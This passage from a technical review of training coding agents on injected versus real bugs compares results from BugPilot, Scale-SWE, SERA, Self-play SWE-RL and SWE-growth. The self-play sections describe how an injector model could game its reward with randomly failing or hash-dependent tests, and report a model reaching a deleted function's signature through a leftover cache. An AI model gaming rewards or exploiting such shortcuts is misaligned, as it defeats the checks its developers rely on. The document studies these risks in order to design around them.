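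PR Mirror is also an imperfect substitute for real issues. Tao and colleagues tried it and judged the resulting tasks lower in quality than tasks collected directly from pull requests, but they give no figures.

### Do accidental bugs teach more?

BugPilot's FeatAdd bugs, which an agent introduces by accident while adding a feature, are meant to be better training material than deliberate ones. Sonwane and colleagues tested this in two stages. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 5,621 trajectories from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the teacher. They then made several copies of that model and trained each on about 1,200 further trajectories from a single kind of bug:

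| Second stage of training | Resolve rate | Extra tasks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | – |
| BugInstruct (the same agent plants bugs on purpose) | 49.9% | 0 |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% | 3 |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% | 4 |
| FeatAdd | 51.9% | 10 |

Each score is an average over three runs. Sonwane and colleagues conclude that accidental bugs provide more efficient training data than deliberate ones, and the ranking fits that conclusion. But FeatAdd leads R2E-Gym by only six tasks and SWE-smith by seven.

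Shen and colleagues measured how much such scores vary by chance. They evaluated 78 models or settings three times each on the same benchmark, and found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. If BugPilot's runs vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1 point:

√(1.2²/3 + 1.2²/3) ≈ 0.98

FeatAdd's 1.2-point lead over R2E-Gym is well within that noise. Its 2.1-point gain over no second stage is just outside it, but is less convincing because it is the best of four attempts. Shen and colleagues advise scepticism about any improvement below 2 or 3 points when there are only three runs.

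The 14-billion-parameter version of the experiment doesn't support the claim. There, the second stage on FeatAdd bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, or by about four tasks. Another table in the paper gives 41.1% for the FeatAdd model, which would mean no change. (The abstract also credits the best 14B model with 54.6%, which is the 32B model's score. The tables give 45.3%.)

Results on the harder parts of the benchmark are mixed. On 155 tasks that strong models often fail, the FeatAdd model solved an average of 10, compared with 8.7 for SWE-smith and 8.3 for R2E-Gym. On 45 tasks that engineers expected to take over an hour, SWE-smith averaged 7 and FeatAdd 6.3. On the 40 tasks whose fixes span several files, no model in the comparison solved more than one on average. FeatAdd should have had an advantage on these tasks, since its bugs span several files and SWE-smith's usually change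 only one.

The best BugPilot model, which scored 54.6%, was trained on about 9,000 trajectories from FeatAdd, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith together. It solved about 24 more tasks than the model without a second training stage. No matching run replaced the FeatAdd bugs with other bugs, so the gain may come mostly from having more data.

If training on accidental bugs does work better, a 32B student solves perhaps a few more tasks in 500. Agents also use far more tokens to create these bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 41% of them, compared with 66% of the SWE-smith bugs, so each successful trajectory takes more attempts.

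### A larger comparison with real pull requests

The most discouraging result for injected bugs comes from Zhao and colleagues. They built a dataset called Scale-SWE, with 100,000 tasks based on real pull requests. To compare it with older datasets, they used one teacher (DeepSeek-V3.2), one student (Qwen3-30B-A3B) and one procedure for all three:

| Training data | Faulty code | Projects | Tasks available | Student's resolve rate |
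|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 22.0% |
| SWE-smith | Mostly injected | 128 | 50,000 | 54.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Organic | 11 | 2,400 | 54.8% |
| Scale-SWE | Organic | 5,200 | 100,000 | 64.0% |

Training on SWE-smith gave very slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, though SWE-smith has about 20 times as many tasks. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that synthetic data has diminishing returns, and conclude that realistic data is inherently more effective than larger amounts of synthetic data.

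The experiment doesn't show whether injected bugs are as useful for training as real issues. The student trained on SWE-smith's injected bugs and the one trained on SWE-Gym's real issues differed by one task out of 500, which is a tie. But the paper doesn't report how many trajectories either student trained on, giving that number only for Scale-SWE (71,498). If the numbers were similar, the two kinds of bug were equally useful, but if the SWE-smith student trained on many more trajectories, the real issues were more useful per trajectory.

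Scale-SWE's 47-task lead over SWE-smith is certainly real. But Scale-SWE covers 40 times as many projects and probably had more trajectories. The researchers made five attempts per task, so SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks could yield at most 12,190 successful trajectories, and Scale-SWE had nearly six times that many.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence that drawing bugs from more projects helps even when the amount of training data stays the same. They trained four student models on 700 trajectories each, all on procedural bugs, from pools of 4, 25, 50 and 100 projects. Each doubling of the number of projects improved the results by about the same amount. Going from 128 projects to 5,200 takes more than five doublings. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues that far, but it could explain a good part of Scale-SWE's lead even if the bugs were of equal quality.

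A cleaner experiment would inject bugs into the Scale-SWE projects and train on equal numbers of trajectories from the injected and organic bugs. The containers already exist, so most of the cost would come from running the teacher model.

### Mixing the two

Researchers often combine injected and organic bugs. The SWE-Lego dataset has 18,409 tasks from real pull requests and 13,710 made with SWE-smith's rewriting and rule-based methods. Reference patches for the real tasks average 138 lines in 3.7 files, compared with 19 lines in one file for the injected ones.

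The injected tasks nevertheless supplied most of the training data. The teacher, an open Qwen model, produced 9,100 usable trajectories from them (66 per 100 tasks) and 5,010 from the real tasks (27 per 100). Rejection sampling therefore skews a mixed dataset towards the bugs the teacher solves most often.

Tao and colleagues report that the real tasks provide most of the benefit and that the score keeps rising as they add injected bugs from the same projects. Adding these bugs also increased the number of trajectories, so the result shows only that injected bugs are better than no additional data once the real tasks have run out. That is still useful because most projects have few real issues that meet the requirements.

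Other work follows the same approach. *SWE-Master* (2026) pools SWE-smith with SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench, another collection of real issues. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) relies on injection at a larger scale, filtering about 140,000 candidate bugs from 77 projects down to 60,000.

### Reinforcement learning on injected bugs

Sonwane and colleagues also used FeatAdd bugs for reinforcement learning. They started from the 32B model that had finished the first stage of training. In each of 25 steps, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 bugs, for a total of 12,800 attempts.

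Reinforcement learning raised the resolve rate from 49.9% to 52.4%, or by about 13 tasks. That is only two tasks more than the gain from fine-tuning on Claude's trajectories with the same kind of bug. Reinforcement learning took about 3,200 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a typical fine-tuning run, not counting the compute for running the teacher. It also raised the 14B model's score by about five tasks, while fine-tuning had lowered it.

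The researchers didn't run reinforcement learning on any other kind of bug. The result shows that injected bugs can work for this purpose, but training on SWE-smith's bugs or on real issues might have produced the same gain.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the eight attempts at the same bug and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that bug. Sonwane and colleagues suggest this as one reason the model made no progress on the hardest real tasks. A fixed set of bugs also becomes less useful as the model improves, because more of them become too easy. Self-play, covered in the next section, is meant to avoid this by generating new bugs during training.

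### The same bugs with different teachers

The choice of teacher and student makes far more difference than the choice of bugs. Three groups have trained models of about 30 billion parameters on SWE-smith bugs alone:

| Student | Teacher | Before training | After training | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8% | 40.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.4% | 25.3% | Shen and colleagues |
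| Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.0% | 54.6% | Zhao and colleagues |

In the second row, training on almost 4,800 trajectories on injected bugs added surprisingly little, less than a point. Shen and colleagues limited the model to 32,000 tokens of context (the text it can take in at once), which lowers scores. But an older Qwen 2.5 model trained on SWE-smith data reached 32.6% under the same limit. Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith was unintentionally tuned to the older model.

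The third row suggests that the bugs weren't the problem, since a similar Qwen 3 model gained more than 30 points when trained on a newer teacher's trajectories for SWE-smith bugs, although it also had a much longer context. The style of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories is a more likely cause. Qwen 3 can reason at length before acting, and imitating a teacher that shows little reasoning may have suppressed that reasoning.

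Two other experiments support that explanation. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,200 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that writes out its reasoning in full. The trained model scored 41.0%. When they instead trained Qwen3-32B on the same trajectories with the reasoning deleted, leaving only the actions, it scored 23.0%, slightly below its score before training.

In BugPilot, GPT-5 solved more bugs of every kind than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but a student model trained on GPT-5's trajectories scored only 31.4%, compared with 49.9% for one trained on Claude's. That gap is 18.5 points, while scores in BugPilot's second stage varied by only 2 points across kinds of bug. On the SWE-smith and R2E-Gym bugs, GPT-5 averaged less than one written explanation per trajectory alongside its actions, while Claude averaged more than 30.

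### Training without injected bugs

SERA doesn't use test-verified bugs at all. Shen and colleagues start with working code, choose a function at random and tell the teacher model that it has a certain type of problem, drawn from a list of 51. Usually nobody has injected such a problem. The teacher explores the code and makes a change, such as a small fix, a clearer name or better documentation, then writes a pull-request-style description of it. In a second run, the teacher receives only this description and tries to reproduce the change.

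The researchers then compare the two patches line by line, without running any tests:

r = (lines that appear in both patches) / (lines in the first patch)

Suppose the teacher is told that the `page_count` function from the earlier sections has a problem with input validation. It might add two lines, one that checks for a negative number of items and one that raises an error. If the second patch has the same check but a different error message, one of the two lines matches and r is 0.5. Both patches may be correct, so r measures agreement more than correctness.

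Shen and colleagues compared SERA with SWE-smith, using the same teacher (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), the same student (Qwen3-32B), and 4,776 trajectories each. The student trained on SERA data resolved 30.0% of tasks, and the student trained on SWE-smith data resolved 25.3%. That gap of 24 tasks is much larger than the noise. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the teacher and a longer context, SERA reached 48.5%, close to the 49.9% that Sonwane and colleagues reported for their first stage. For both comparisons, the researchers kept only SERA trajectories with r = 1.

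They also tested whether this filter matters. Students trained on trajectories with high agreement did no better than students trained on unchecked trajectories, at any training set size up to 7,400. This is limited evidence against the filter, because the difference was fairly close to significant (p = 0.066) with only three runs per setting, and the unchecked set seems to include good trajectories as well as bad ones. The result suggests that many failed attempts in the training data do little harm, but training only on failures might work much worse.

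Tao and colleagues found something similar with real tests. Adding 4,000 trajectories in which the teacher found the right file but failed to repair the bug raised their 8B student's score from 41.0% to 42.2%. That is a gain of only six tasks, but the failed trajectories did no obvious harm.

### Habits or knowledge of bugs?

Shen and colleagues suggest that student models mainly learn skills such as interpreting a request, navigating a codebase and turning an intention into an edit. If so, it wouldn't matter much whether the bugs are realistic, as long as the teacher model has to use those skills to fix them.

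SWE-smith's experiment on difficulty fits this view. Yang and colleagues built four training sets of 500 trajectories, with average difficulty scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on their scale from 1 (easy) to 9 (hard). Students trained on these sets resolved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively, with no clear trend. One reason may be that the sets include only bugs the teacher solved, and the 17% of hard bugs it solved were probably the easiest of them. Still, if students were learning to repair particular kinds of bug, practice on harder ones should have helped at least a little.

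The speed of learning also suggests this. In SERA, training on 400 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score from 24.4% to 33.5%, while going from 7,400 to 16,000 trajectories added only 2.6 points. A few hundred examples can't cover many types of bug, but they may be enough to teach a routine.

Tao and colleagues looked at how their student's failures changed during training on the SWE-Lego mixture. Early on, the student most often failed because it didn't reproduce the bug (39% of failures). That problem disappeared after the first pass through the data, and running out of turns became the most common one. By the end, the student had learned the routine steps and mostly failed at the ones that require understanding the code, either looking in the wrong place or writing an incorrect repair.

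A model may learn even the routine incompletely. Yang and colleagues found that more than a quarter of their 32B student's trajectories repeated the same type of command at least ten times in a row, usually to view parts of a file, compared with under 4% of its teacher's. The student failed in 89% of the trajectories with such repetition.

Some results don't fit the idea that only habits matter. The 7B student learned less from LM Modify bugs than from the others, although the teacher and scaffold were the same. The teacher may not need to explore much to fix such small bugs. If so, the bugs still matter, but because of how much exploration they require.

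Students also do better on a particular project when they are trained on it. Yang and colleagues trained one 7B student on 700 trajectories from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and another on 700 trajectories from 100 projects. On 22 later SymPy issues, the student trained on SymPy resolved 21.2% and the other resolved 13.6%. The same extra training raised their 32B model from 33.3% to 42.4%. Each gain amounts to two issues or fewer.

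Shen and colleagues ran a larger test on Django, which has 231 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A student trained on 8,000 Django trajectories resolved 52.2% of them, compared with 45.6% for a student trained on 10,000 general ones, a difference of about 15 tasks. The Django-trained student also matched its teacher, at least with a short context. But the training data come from five versions of Django spread over the same years as the test issues. The later versions contain the fixes for earlier issues, so the student may have seen some of the repaired code. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using a version of SymPy that predates all their test issues.

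Specialising an agent to one codebase is perhaps the best reason to inject bugs. A company with a private codebase may have few usable issues, but it can make thousands of bugs in the code it cares about. SERA can specialise an agent without any tests, though, so the bugs may be unnecessary even for this.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that correct, verified repairs may become essential once a student model has learned the basic skills, but they couldn't test this at their scale. Almost all the evidence here comes from student models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that learn by imitating a stronger model. The strongest models already have the basic skills and no stronger model to imitate, so they have to learn from whether their own repairs work. The quality and difficulty of the bugs could matter much more for them than these experiments suggest.

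## What happens when one model learns both to plant and to repair bugs?

In self-play, a model makes new bugs during training instead of working through a fixed set. BugLab (2021) did this with two linked models, small bugs and no tests. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent to plant and repair bugs in whole repositories. The agent improved more on real issues with this method, Self-play SWE-RL, than with training on human-written issues. Two other groups later ran the method on different models and got smaller gains.

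### How the agent builds a bug

The agent starts with a container that holds a repository and the software needed to run it. It has to find out which programming language the project uses, which tests exist, and how to run them. For SWE-smith, the researchers had already worked out how to run each project's tests. One prompt makes the model the injector and another makes it the solver. Both roles use the same weights, and training updates them on both jobs at once.

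The injector has to submit five files, which together make up a *bug artifact*:

- a script that runs a selection of the project's tests
- a list of the test files involved
- a parser that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a patch that puts the bug into the code
- a patch that weakens the tests, so that they no longer catch some or all of the bug

The last patch is the unusual one. Suppose the injector deletes the check on `per_page` from the `page_count` function in the earlier sections. A page size of zero now causes a `ZeroDivisionError`, and `test_zero_per_page` fails because it expects a `ValueError`. The injector can hide this by making the test accept any error:

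```diff
-    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
+    with pytest.raises(Exception):
```

All three tests now pass on the faulty code. The solver receives that code together with the same patch in reverse:

```diff
-    with pytest.raises(Exception):
+    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
```

The solver gets the reversed patch instead of a bug report. A fixed prompt presents the patch as an improvement to the test suite and asks the solver to make the code pass. Wei and colleagues also tried having the model write bug reports, but these were often incoherent, copied from the tests or written to the same pattern. They blame the limited language skills of their 32-billion-parameter model and a reward that did not encourage good writing.

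The solver can't succeed by editing the tests, because the training program restores the original test files before scoring a repair. It also can't look up the original code in the project's version history, because the researchers delete that history. But it sees the tests that will decide its reward, so it could learn to satisfy them without properly fixing the bug. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, though they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future.

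Pipelines keep bugs that the existing tests catch, and weakening the tests only partly solves this problem. The solver then works in a repository whose tests miss the bug, as a developer with an organic bug usually does, but the bug is still in code that developers had thought to test.

### Checking the bug

The training program checks each artifact by running it. The selected tests must pass on the original code, and the parser must read their results correctly. The bug patch must change a minimum number of code files and make a minimum number of tests fail. The test-weakening patch must then remove some of those failures.

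Another check, *inverse mutation testing*, tests whether every changed file contributes to the bug. The program starts with the fully broken code, restores one changed file and runs the original tests. It repeats this for each changed file and rejects the artifact if there is a file whose restoration makes no failing test pass. This prevents the injector from padding a one-file bug with harmless edits to other files.

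The rule also excludes some bugs that really involve several files. If every failing test depends on two broken files, restoring either file alone fixes nothing, and the program rejects the bug. An agent can repair each remaining bug at least partly one file at a time.

### Bugs made from failed repairs

If the solver fails, its patch can become the starting point for another task, which Wei and colleagues call a *higher-order bug*. In the example, the solver might make `page_count` return 0 when the page size is zero. The test still fails because it expects an error. The next attempt starts from this code, so the solver has to replace a wrong check instead of adding a missing one.

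These bugs are accidental, like those from FeatAdd and LM Rewrite, because the solver was trying to write correct code. They also add variety, because many of the injector's bugs are deletions, which the solver has to rewrite from scratch, whereas a failed repair usually leaves code to correct. The researchers stop at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

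### How the rewards work

The solver gets +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the *solve rate* s, the share of the solver's attempts that repair the bug:

- −1 if the artifact fails the checks
- −0.8 if no attempt succeeds or all of them do
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A solve rate of 0.25 gives the injector a reward of 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55. At 0.5 the reward falls to 0.1, and at 0.75 it is −0.35, so the injector does best with bugs that are hard but possible to solve. An unsolvable bug brings a slightly smaller penalty than an invalid one, so passing the checks improves the injector's reward even before it gets the difficulty right.

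The solver usually makes eight attempts per bug, and with so few, a very hard bug often looks unsolvable. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The injector's average reward for a valid bug is then

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is about −0.28 for p = 0.05, 0.05 for p = 0.1, and 0.09 for p = 0.5. It peaks at about 0.37 when p ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2, where the curve is fairly flat, so a more precise target would benefit the injector little.

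### Why this isn't like chess

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, and Wei and colleagues hope for something similar in software. But they point out that while a chess player can beat a strong opponent only by playing well, an injector can earn its ideal reward with bugs that teach the solver nothing.

For example, the injector could write a test that fails at random most of the time. It would then control the solver's success rate, and the solver could do nothing to improve it. A rule against random tests wouldn't prevent this, because the injector could make the result depend on a hash of the solver's code. If the injector couldn't change the tests, it could hide random failures in the program and make the rest of the code unreadable.

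An injector could also concentrate on one narrow kind of difficulty. In arithmetic, it could assign only multiplications, making them longer as the solver improved. In software, it could hide the same type of bug in increasingly confusing code. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) addresses a less extreme problem, *distribution drift*, in which the injected bugs gradually move away from the kinds found in practice. The next section covers this problem.

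Wei and colleagues propose limiting self-play. They base it on real repositories and recommend keeping the injector close to its original instructions, instead of training it until it finds the best possible strategy. If they are right, self-play can supply more practice than a fixed set of bugs, but, unlike in chess, longer training won't necessarily keep improving the solver.

### Results on real issues

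The starting model was a version of Meta's Code World Model that had been fine-tuned but had not gone through the final stage of reinforcement learning. After self-play, its resolve rate was 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified (about 52 more of the 500 tasks) and 7.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro (about 57 more of 731). Wei and colleagues report a typical standard error of about 2 points for comparisons on Verified, so chance can't explain the improvement on that benchmark.

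The baseline was the same starting model trained on human-written or human-curated issues, with tests supplied, in the same containers and with the same training settings. The self-play model stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. The gains of 10.4 and 7.8 points are over the starting model, not the baseline. Both benchmarks describe their tasks in ordinary language, while self-play used only tests, so what the model learned carried over to a different kind of instruction.

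The model could already work from an issue before self-play began, though. According to *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on the model, its developers had used reinforcement learning to train earlier versions to solve software issues, then added successful trajectories to the fine-tuning data. Self-play therefore preserved or improved an existing ability.

This history may also have put the human-issue baseline at a disadvantage. If the earlier trajectories came from many of the same issues, the model had already learned part of what it could from them. Unfair tests may have hurt the baseline too. OpenAI found many of them in benchmarks built from real issues, and a training set could have the same problem, whereas in self-play the solver sees what the tests require. The baseline result is good evidence that injected bugs can replace human issues at this stage of training, but weaker evidence that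 they are inherently better.

A standard run used 512 H100 GPUs for 150 training steps and about 2.5 billion tokens. The researchers couldn't train for much longer because the model became unstable and started to produce gibberish. They don't know whether self-play caused this.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Wei and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and compared the average resolve rate over both benchmarks, 1,231 tasks in all.

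When the injector was told only to introduce bugs, most were one-line edits such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and the solver learned the least. The solver learned more when the injector had to remove large pieces of code. The best version combined removal with a second prompt that told the injector to look through the project's history for old fixes or improvements and undo some of them, much as PR Mirror does. All three versions improved on the starting model.

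Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a similar method called feature deletion to train its Composer 2.5 model, released in 2026. An agent deletes a feature while keeping the rest of the program working, and the model must rebuild the feature. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. Removing code is particularly vulnerable to this kind of shortcut because the answer was once in the container and can leave traces.

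Training only on injection made the agent worse at repair. Training only on repair, with a fixed set of solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, helped less than full self-play. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a changing supply of bugs. Planting bugs may also be useful practice in itself, since the injector has to explore the project, run tests and work out which code the tests depend on. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, because the repair-only agent had neither a changing supply of bugs nor practice at planting them.

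Replacing the injector's elaborate reward with +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one gave results that were almost as good. The researchers suspect that a single noisy number gives the injector too little information about what made a bug hard. The bugs still change during training because the injector changes, but there is little evidence that it learns to match them to the solver's ability.

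Training on fewer, more relevant projects didn't help either. Wei and colleagues tried 23 repositories from the two benchmarks, using versions from before any of the test issues, and did no better than with a larger set of other projects. They attribute this to too little variety among the 23 projects. Specialising on SymPy and Django, however, did produce gains in the previous section.

### Bugs that teach the solver nothing

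Liang and colleagues, who developed SWE-growth, found that many valid bugs produce no learning signal, which is a more basic problem with matching bugs to the solver.

Like BugPilot, they used GRPO, which learns only from bugs with mixed results. It gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed attempt about −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

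A short proof in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that if a model has probability p of repairing a bug on each attempt, G attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ and all succeed with probability pᴳ. A model with a 10% chance of repairing a bug would fail every time in 66% of sets of four attempts, and in 43% of sets of eight.

To see how common such groups are, Liang and colleagues generated bugs from 32 real issues, eight in each of four programming languages. Their student, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, made four attempts at each bug:

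| Outcome of the four attempts | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 47 | 74.6% |
| All succeeded | 3 | 4.8% |
| Mixed | 13 | 20.6% |

The student could learn from only 13 of the 63 groups, and most of these came from a few of the original issues. Nearly four fifths of its attempts were on bugs that contributed nothing to its training.

Extra attempts help only a little. In a later comparison with a different mix of bugs, every attempt failed in 34.9% of groups with four attempts and 32.1% of groups with eight. Most of the bugs in these failed groups were evidently well beyond the student, so bad luck was not the main reason for the failures.

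Rewarding an injector for difficulty alone produces a weaker solver. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for the model that generates bugs. The solver reached 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified when the reward was the share of failed attempts, and 48.8% when the reward favoured bugs that about half the attempts solved. It reached 50.4% with the best of the simpler alternatives to difficulty, which favoured bugs that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as a set of 100 trusted tasks. A bug that no attempt solves doesn't change the weights, so this reward doesn't favour it.

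*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance during GRPO training and the share of problems on which it fails every attempt. Some of this correlation is expected because weaker models fail more often, so it doesn't show how much the lack of a training signal from those problems hurts performance.

Several methods reduce the computing time wasted on these groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that replace uninformative groups with new ones or predict which problems to skip. Another method creates a signal from how uncertain the model was about each word. None of these gives the student an example of a successful repair for a bug it can't solve.

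### Adding a teacher

SWE-growth uses a second model to supply those examples. The teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 17 of the 47 bugs that the student had failed every time, and it solved 9 of those 17 in at least two of four attempts. If those 9 count as usable, the number of informative bugs rises from 13 to 22 out of 63. The teacher failed all four attempts on the other 30 bugs.

Training has two stages. First, Liang and colleagues fine-tune the student on the teacher's repairs for bugs that the student never solved and the teacher solved at least half the time. The student then attempts the bugs again. The second stage is reinforcement learning on the bugs that the student now solves in some attempts but not all, if the teacher solves them more often. In a small trial, 3 of 5 bugs that the student had never solved were solved in some attempts but not all after the first stage.

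The injector is a separate copy of the student's original model. It earns a reward when its bug is suitable for either stage, so a bug the student can't solve may still earn one if the teacher can solve it. In Self-play SWE-RL, the same bug would bring the injector a penalty of 0.8. Training made the injector's bugs easier overall. The share that the student solved in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, and the share that the teacher solved in all four rose from 39.1% to 60.0%.

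Liang and colleagues started with 101 real issues from 92 repositories. They applied each developer's fix and had the injector break the repaired code in a new way. After a short warm-up on another model's trajectories, they ran two rounds of training and tested the student on SWE-Bench Pro and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers general tasks in a command-line terminal:

| Training | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
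|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's repairs only | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play SWE-RL, re-run | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play SWE-RL with the teacher added | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

SWE-growth's gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 29 tasks out of 731, much larger than the variation between the three evaluation runs. Its lead over plain fine-tuning is less than a point and could be due to chance, though SWE-growth used 101 issues while the fine-tuned model used about 6,800 tasks. Self-play has a much clearer advantage on Terminal-Bench, where fine-tuning alone seems not to have helped.

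The student did more than copy the teacher. After one round without the warm-up, it solved 20 tasks that neither the teacher nor the original student had solved in their own evaluations. The student also improved with a weaker teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved slightly fewer benchmark tasks than the student did. After training with it, the student solved 208 of the 688 tasks that all the models completed, up from 195. A teacher's usefulness seems to depend on whether it can solve some of the particular bugs that the student can't.

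The improvement is surprisingly large given how little training produced it. In the first round after the warm-up, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on 36 recorded actions in five updates, then did reinforcement learning on nine groups of attempts. They trained only a small set of added weights, at one sixtieth of the learning rate in Self-play SWE-RL. Repeated evaluations of one trained model can't show whether another training run would gain as much.

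### Two re-runs with smaller gains

In the SWE-growth comparison, Self-play SWE-RL raised the student from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, or by about ten tasks. Given the variation between evaluation runs, that could be no improvement at all. The warm-up alone had brought the student to 28.2%, which leaves 0.9 points for self-play itself. Xiao and colleagues also re-ran the method, on a smaller model, and got a result in between:

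| | Original | Re-run by Xiao and colleagues | Re-run by Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Code World Model, 32B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
| Amount of training | 150 steps, 2.5 billion tokens | 36,000 bugs in three rounds | Two rounds from 101 issues, after a warm-up |
| Gain on SWE-bench Verified | 10.4 points | 4.4 points | – |
| Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | 7.8 points | 3.4 points | 1.4 points |

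The models differ in more than size. The original started from a checkpoint that had not yet had its final reinforcement learning, so there may have been easy gains left. Qwen3-Coder was a finished product, and its developers may already have made those gains. Qwen3-Coder also uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

Liang and colleagues also worked on a far smaller scale. The closely related version with a teacher used about 100 million tokens for all the attempts by its three models, while the original used 2.5 billion training tokens. The number of attempts per bug is a less likely explanation, because the re-run's score stayed almost exactly the same, at 29.2%, when they doubled the attempts to eight, as in the original.

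Both groups re-ran Self-play SWE-RL as a baseline for their own methods, and researchers generally have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. The re-runs therefore don't refute the original result, but they do show that its gains aren't guaranteed with a different model and a smaller budget.

More rounds of the same training might not close the gap. In the re-run by Xiao and colleagues, the solver's score on SWE-bench Verified levelled off at 48.0% by the fifth round, a point above its third-round score. They attribute this to the fixed pool of repositories, which offers fewer and fewer new kinds of practice. SWE-growth shows a similar pattern. Its best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 32.0% with 101 starting issues to 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000. These differences are small, but they suggest that a model that makes its own bugs still needs a wide range of real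 code to put them in.

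## Does skill at repairing generated bugs carry over to other bug sources?

Training on generated bugs helps with bugs from other sources, but unevenly. In the most controlled experiment, ordinary self-play helped at first, but some of the gains faded as training continued. Adding a small set of reference bugs made the gains larger and steadier.

That experiment comes from *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, by a group at Stanford. Comparisons between injected and organic bugs usually use different code and tests for each, so it is hard to tell how much the bug's source matters. The researchers built BugSourceBench, a benchmark in which the same task appears with bugs from four sources.

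### The same task with four different bugs

The tasks come from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python exercises that make heavy use of libraries. Each asks for a single function and includes a description, tests and a correct solution. The researchers replaced the correct solution with a program that runs but fails at least one test. They got these programs in four ways:

- Human: two annotators made one to four small changes to the correct solution.
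- Human-edited: GPT-5 mini tried to solve the task and failed, and the annotators then changed its program while keeping it incorrect.
- Qwen-7B: the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to solve the task and failed.
- gpt-oss-20b: a stronger open model tried to solve the task and failed.

The model under test sees the description, the faulty program and the test output, and must return a corrected program. The main test set has 127 tasks, each with one bug from every source, for a total of 508 bugs.

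The main weakness is that annotators planted the human bugs on request, with instructions to imitate realistic mistakes such as off-by-one errors and wrong constants. People asked to make a mistake may not make the ones they would make by accident. Andrews and colleagues found hand-planted faults harder to detect than real ones. The human bugs in BugSourceBench, by contrast, are fairly blatant. On average they cause 66% of a task's tests to fail, and nearly a third cause every test to fail.

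The failed attempts by Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b are more natural in one respect, because nobody asked those models to make mistakes. They resemble what a programmer might get from a coding assistant. However, their faults are in new code rather than in code that used to work.

How hard a bug is to repair depends heavily on its source. Claude Sonnet repaired 81.1% of the human bugs, 51.2% of the human-edited ones and 44.9% of those from each of the other two sources. Human bugs are probably easier because they leave most of a correct solution in place, whereas a model's failed attempt may rest on a misunderstanding of the whole task. The source can also change which model repairs more bugs. Claude Sonnet repaired 13 more human bugs than OpenAI's o4-mini, but 7 fewer human-edited ones.

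*RTLReviewBench* (2026) includes a similar comparison for code that describes computer hardware. Twelve models reviewed 42 designs, once with a mistake from AI-written code and once with a mutant, which is a small rule-based edit to correct code. They missed 28 of the 504 AI-written bugs and 9 of the 504 mutants. The models had to detect the bugs, not repair them, but the mutants were again easier than mistakes made while writing the code.

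The Stanford researchers also found that bugs cluster by source. They took the edit that turns each correct solution into its faulty version and ran it through an embedding model, which converts code into lists of numbers that are close together when the code is similar. A bug's nearest neighbours tended to come from its own source, even after the researchers excluded bugs in the same task.

Some of this clustering may reflect harmless differences in the code more than the mistakes themselves. A program that a model writes from scratch has many of these differences from the correct solution, and the edit that turns one into the other includes all of them. Qi and colleagues removed much of that difference by matching injected and historical patches for size and project, and their two judges could barely tell the patches apart.

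### Early gains and later losses

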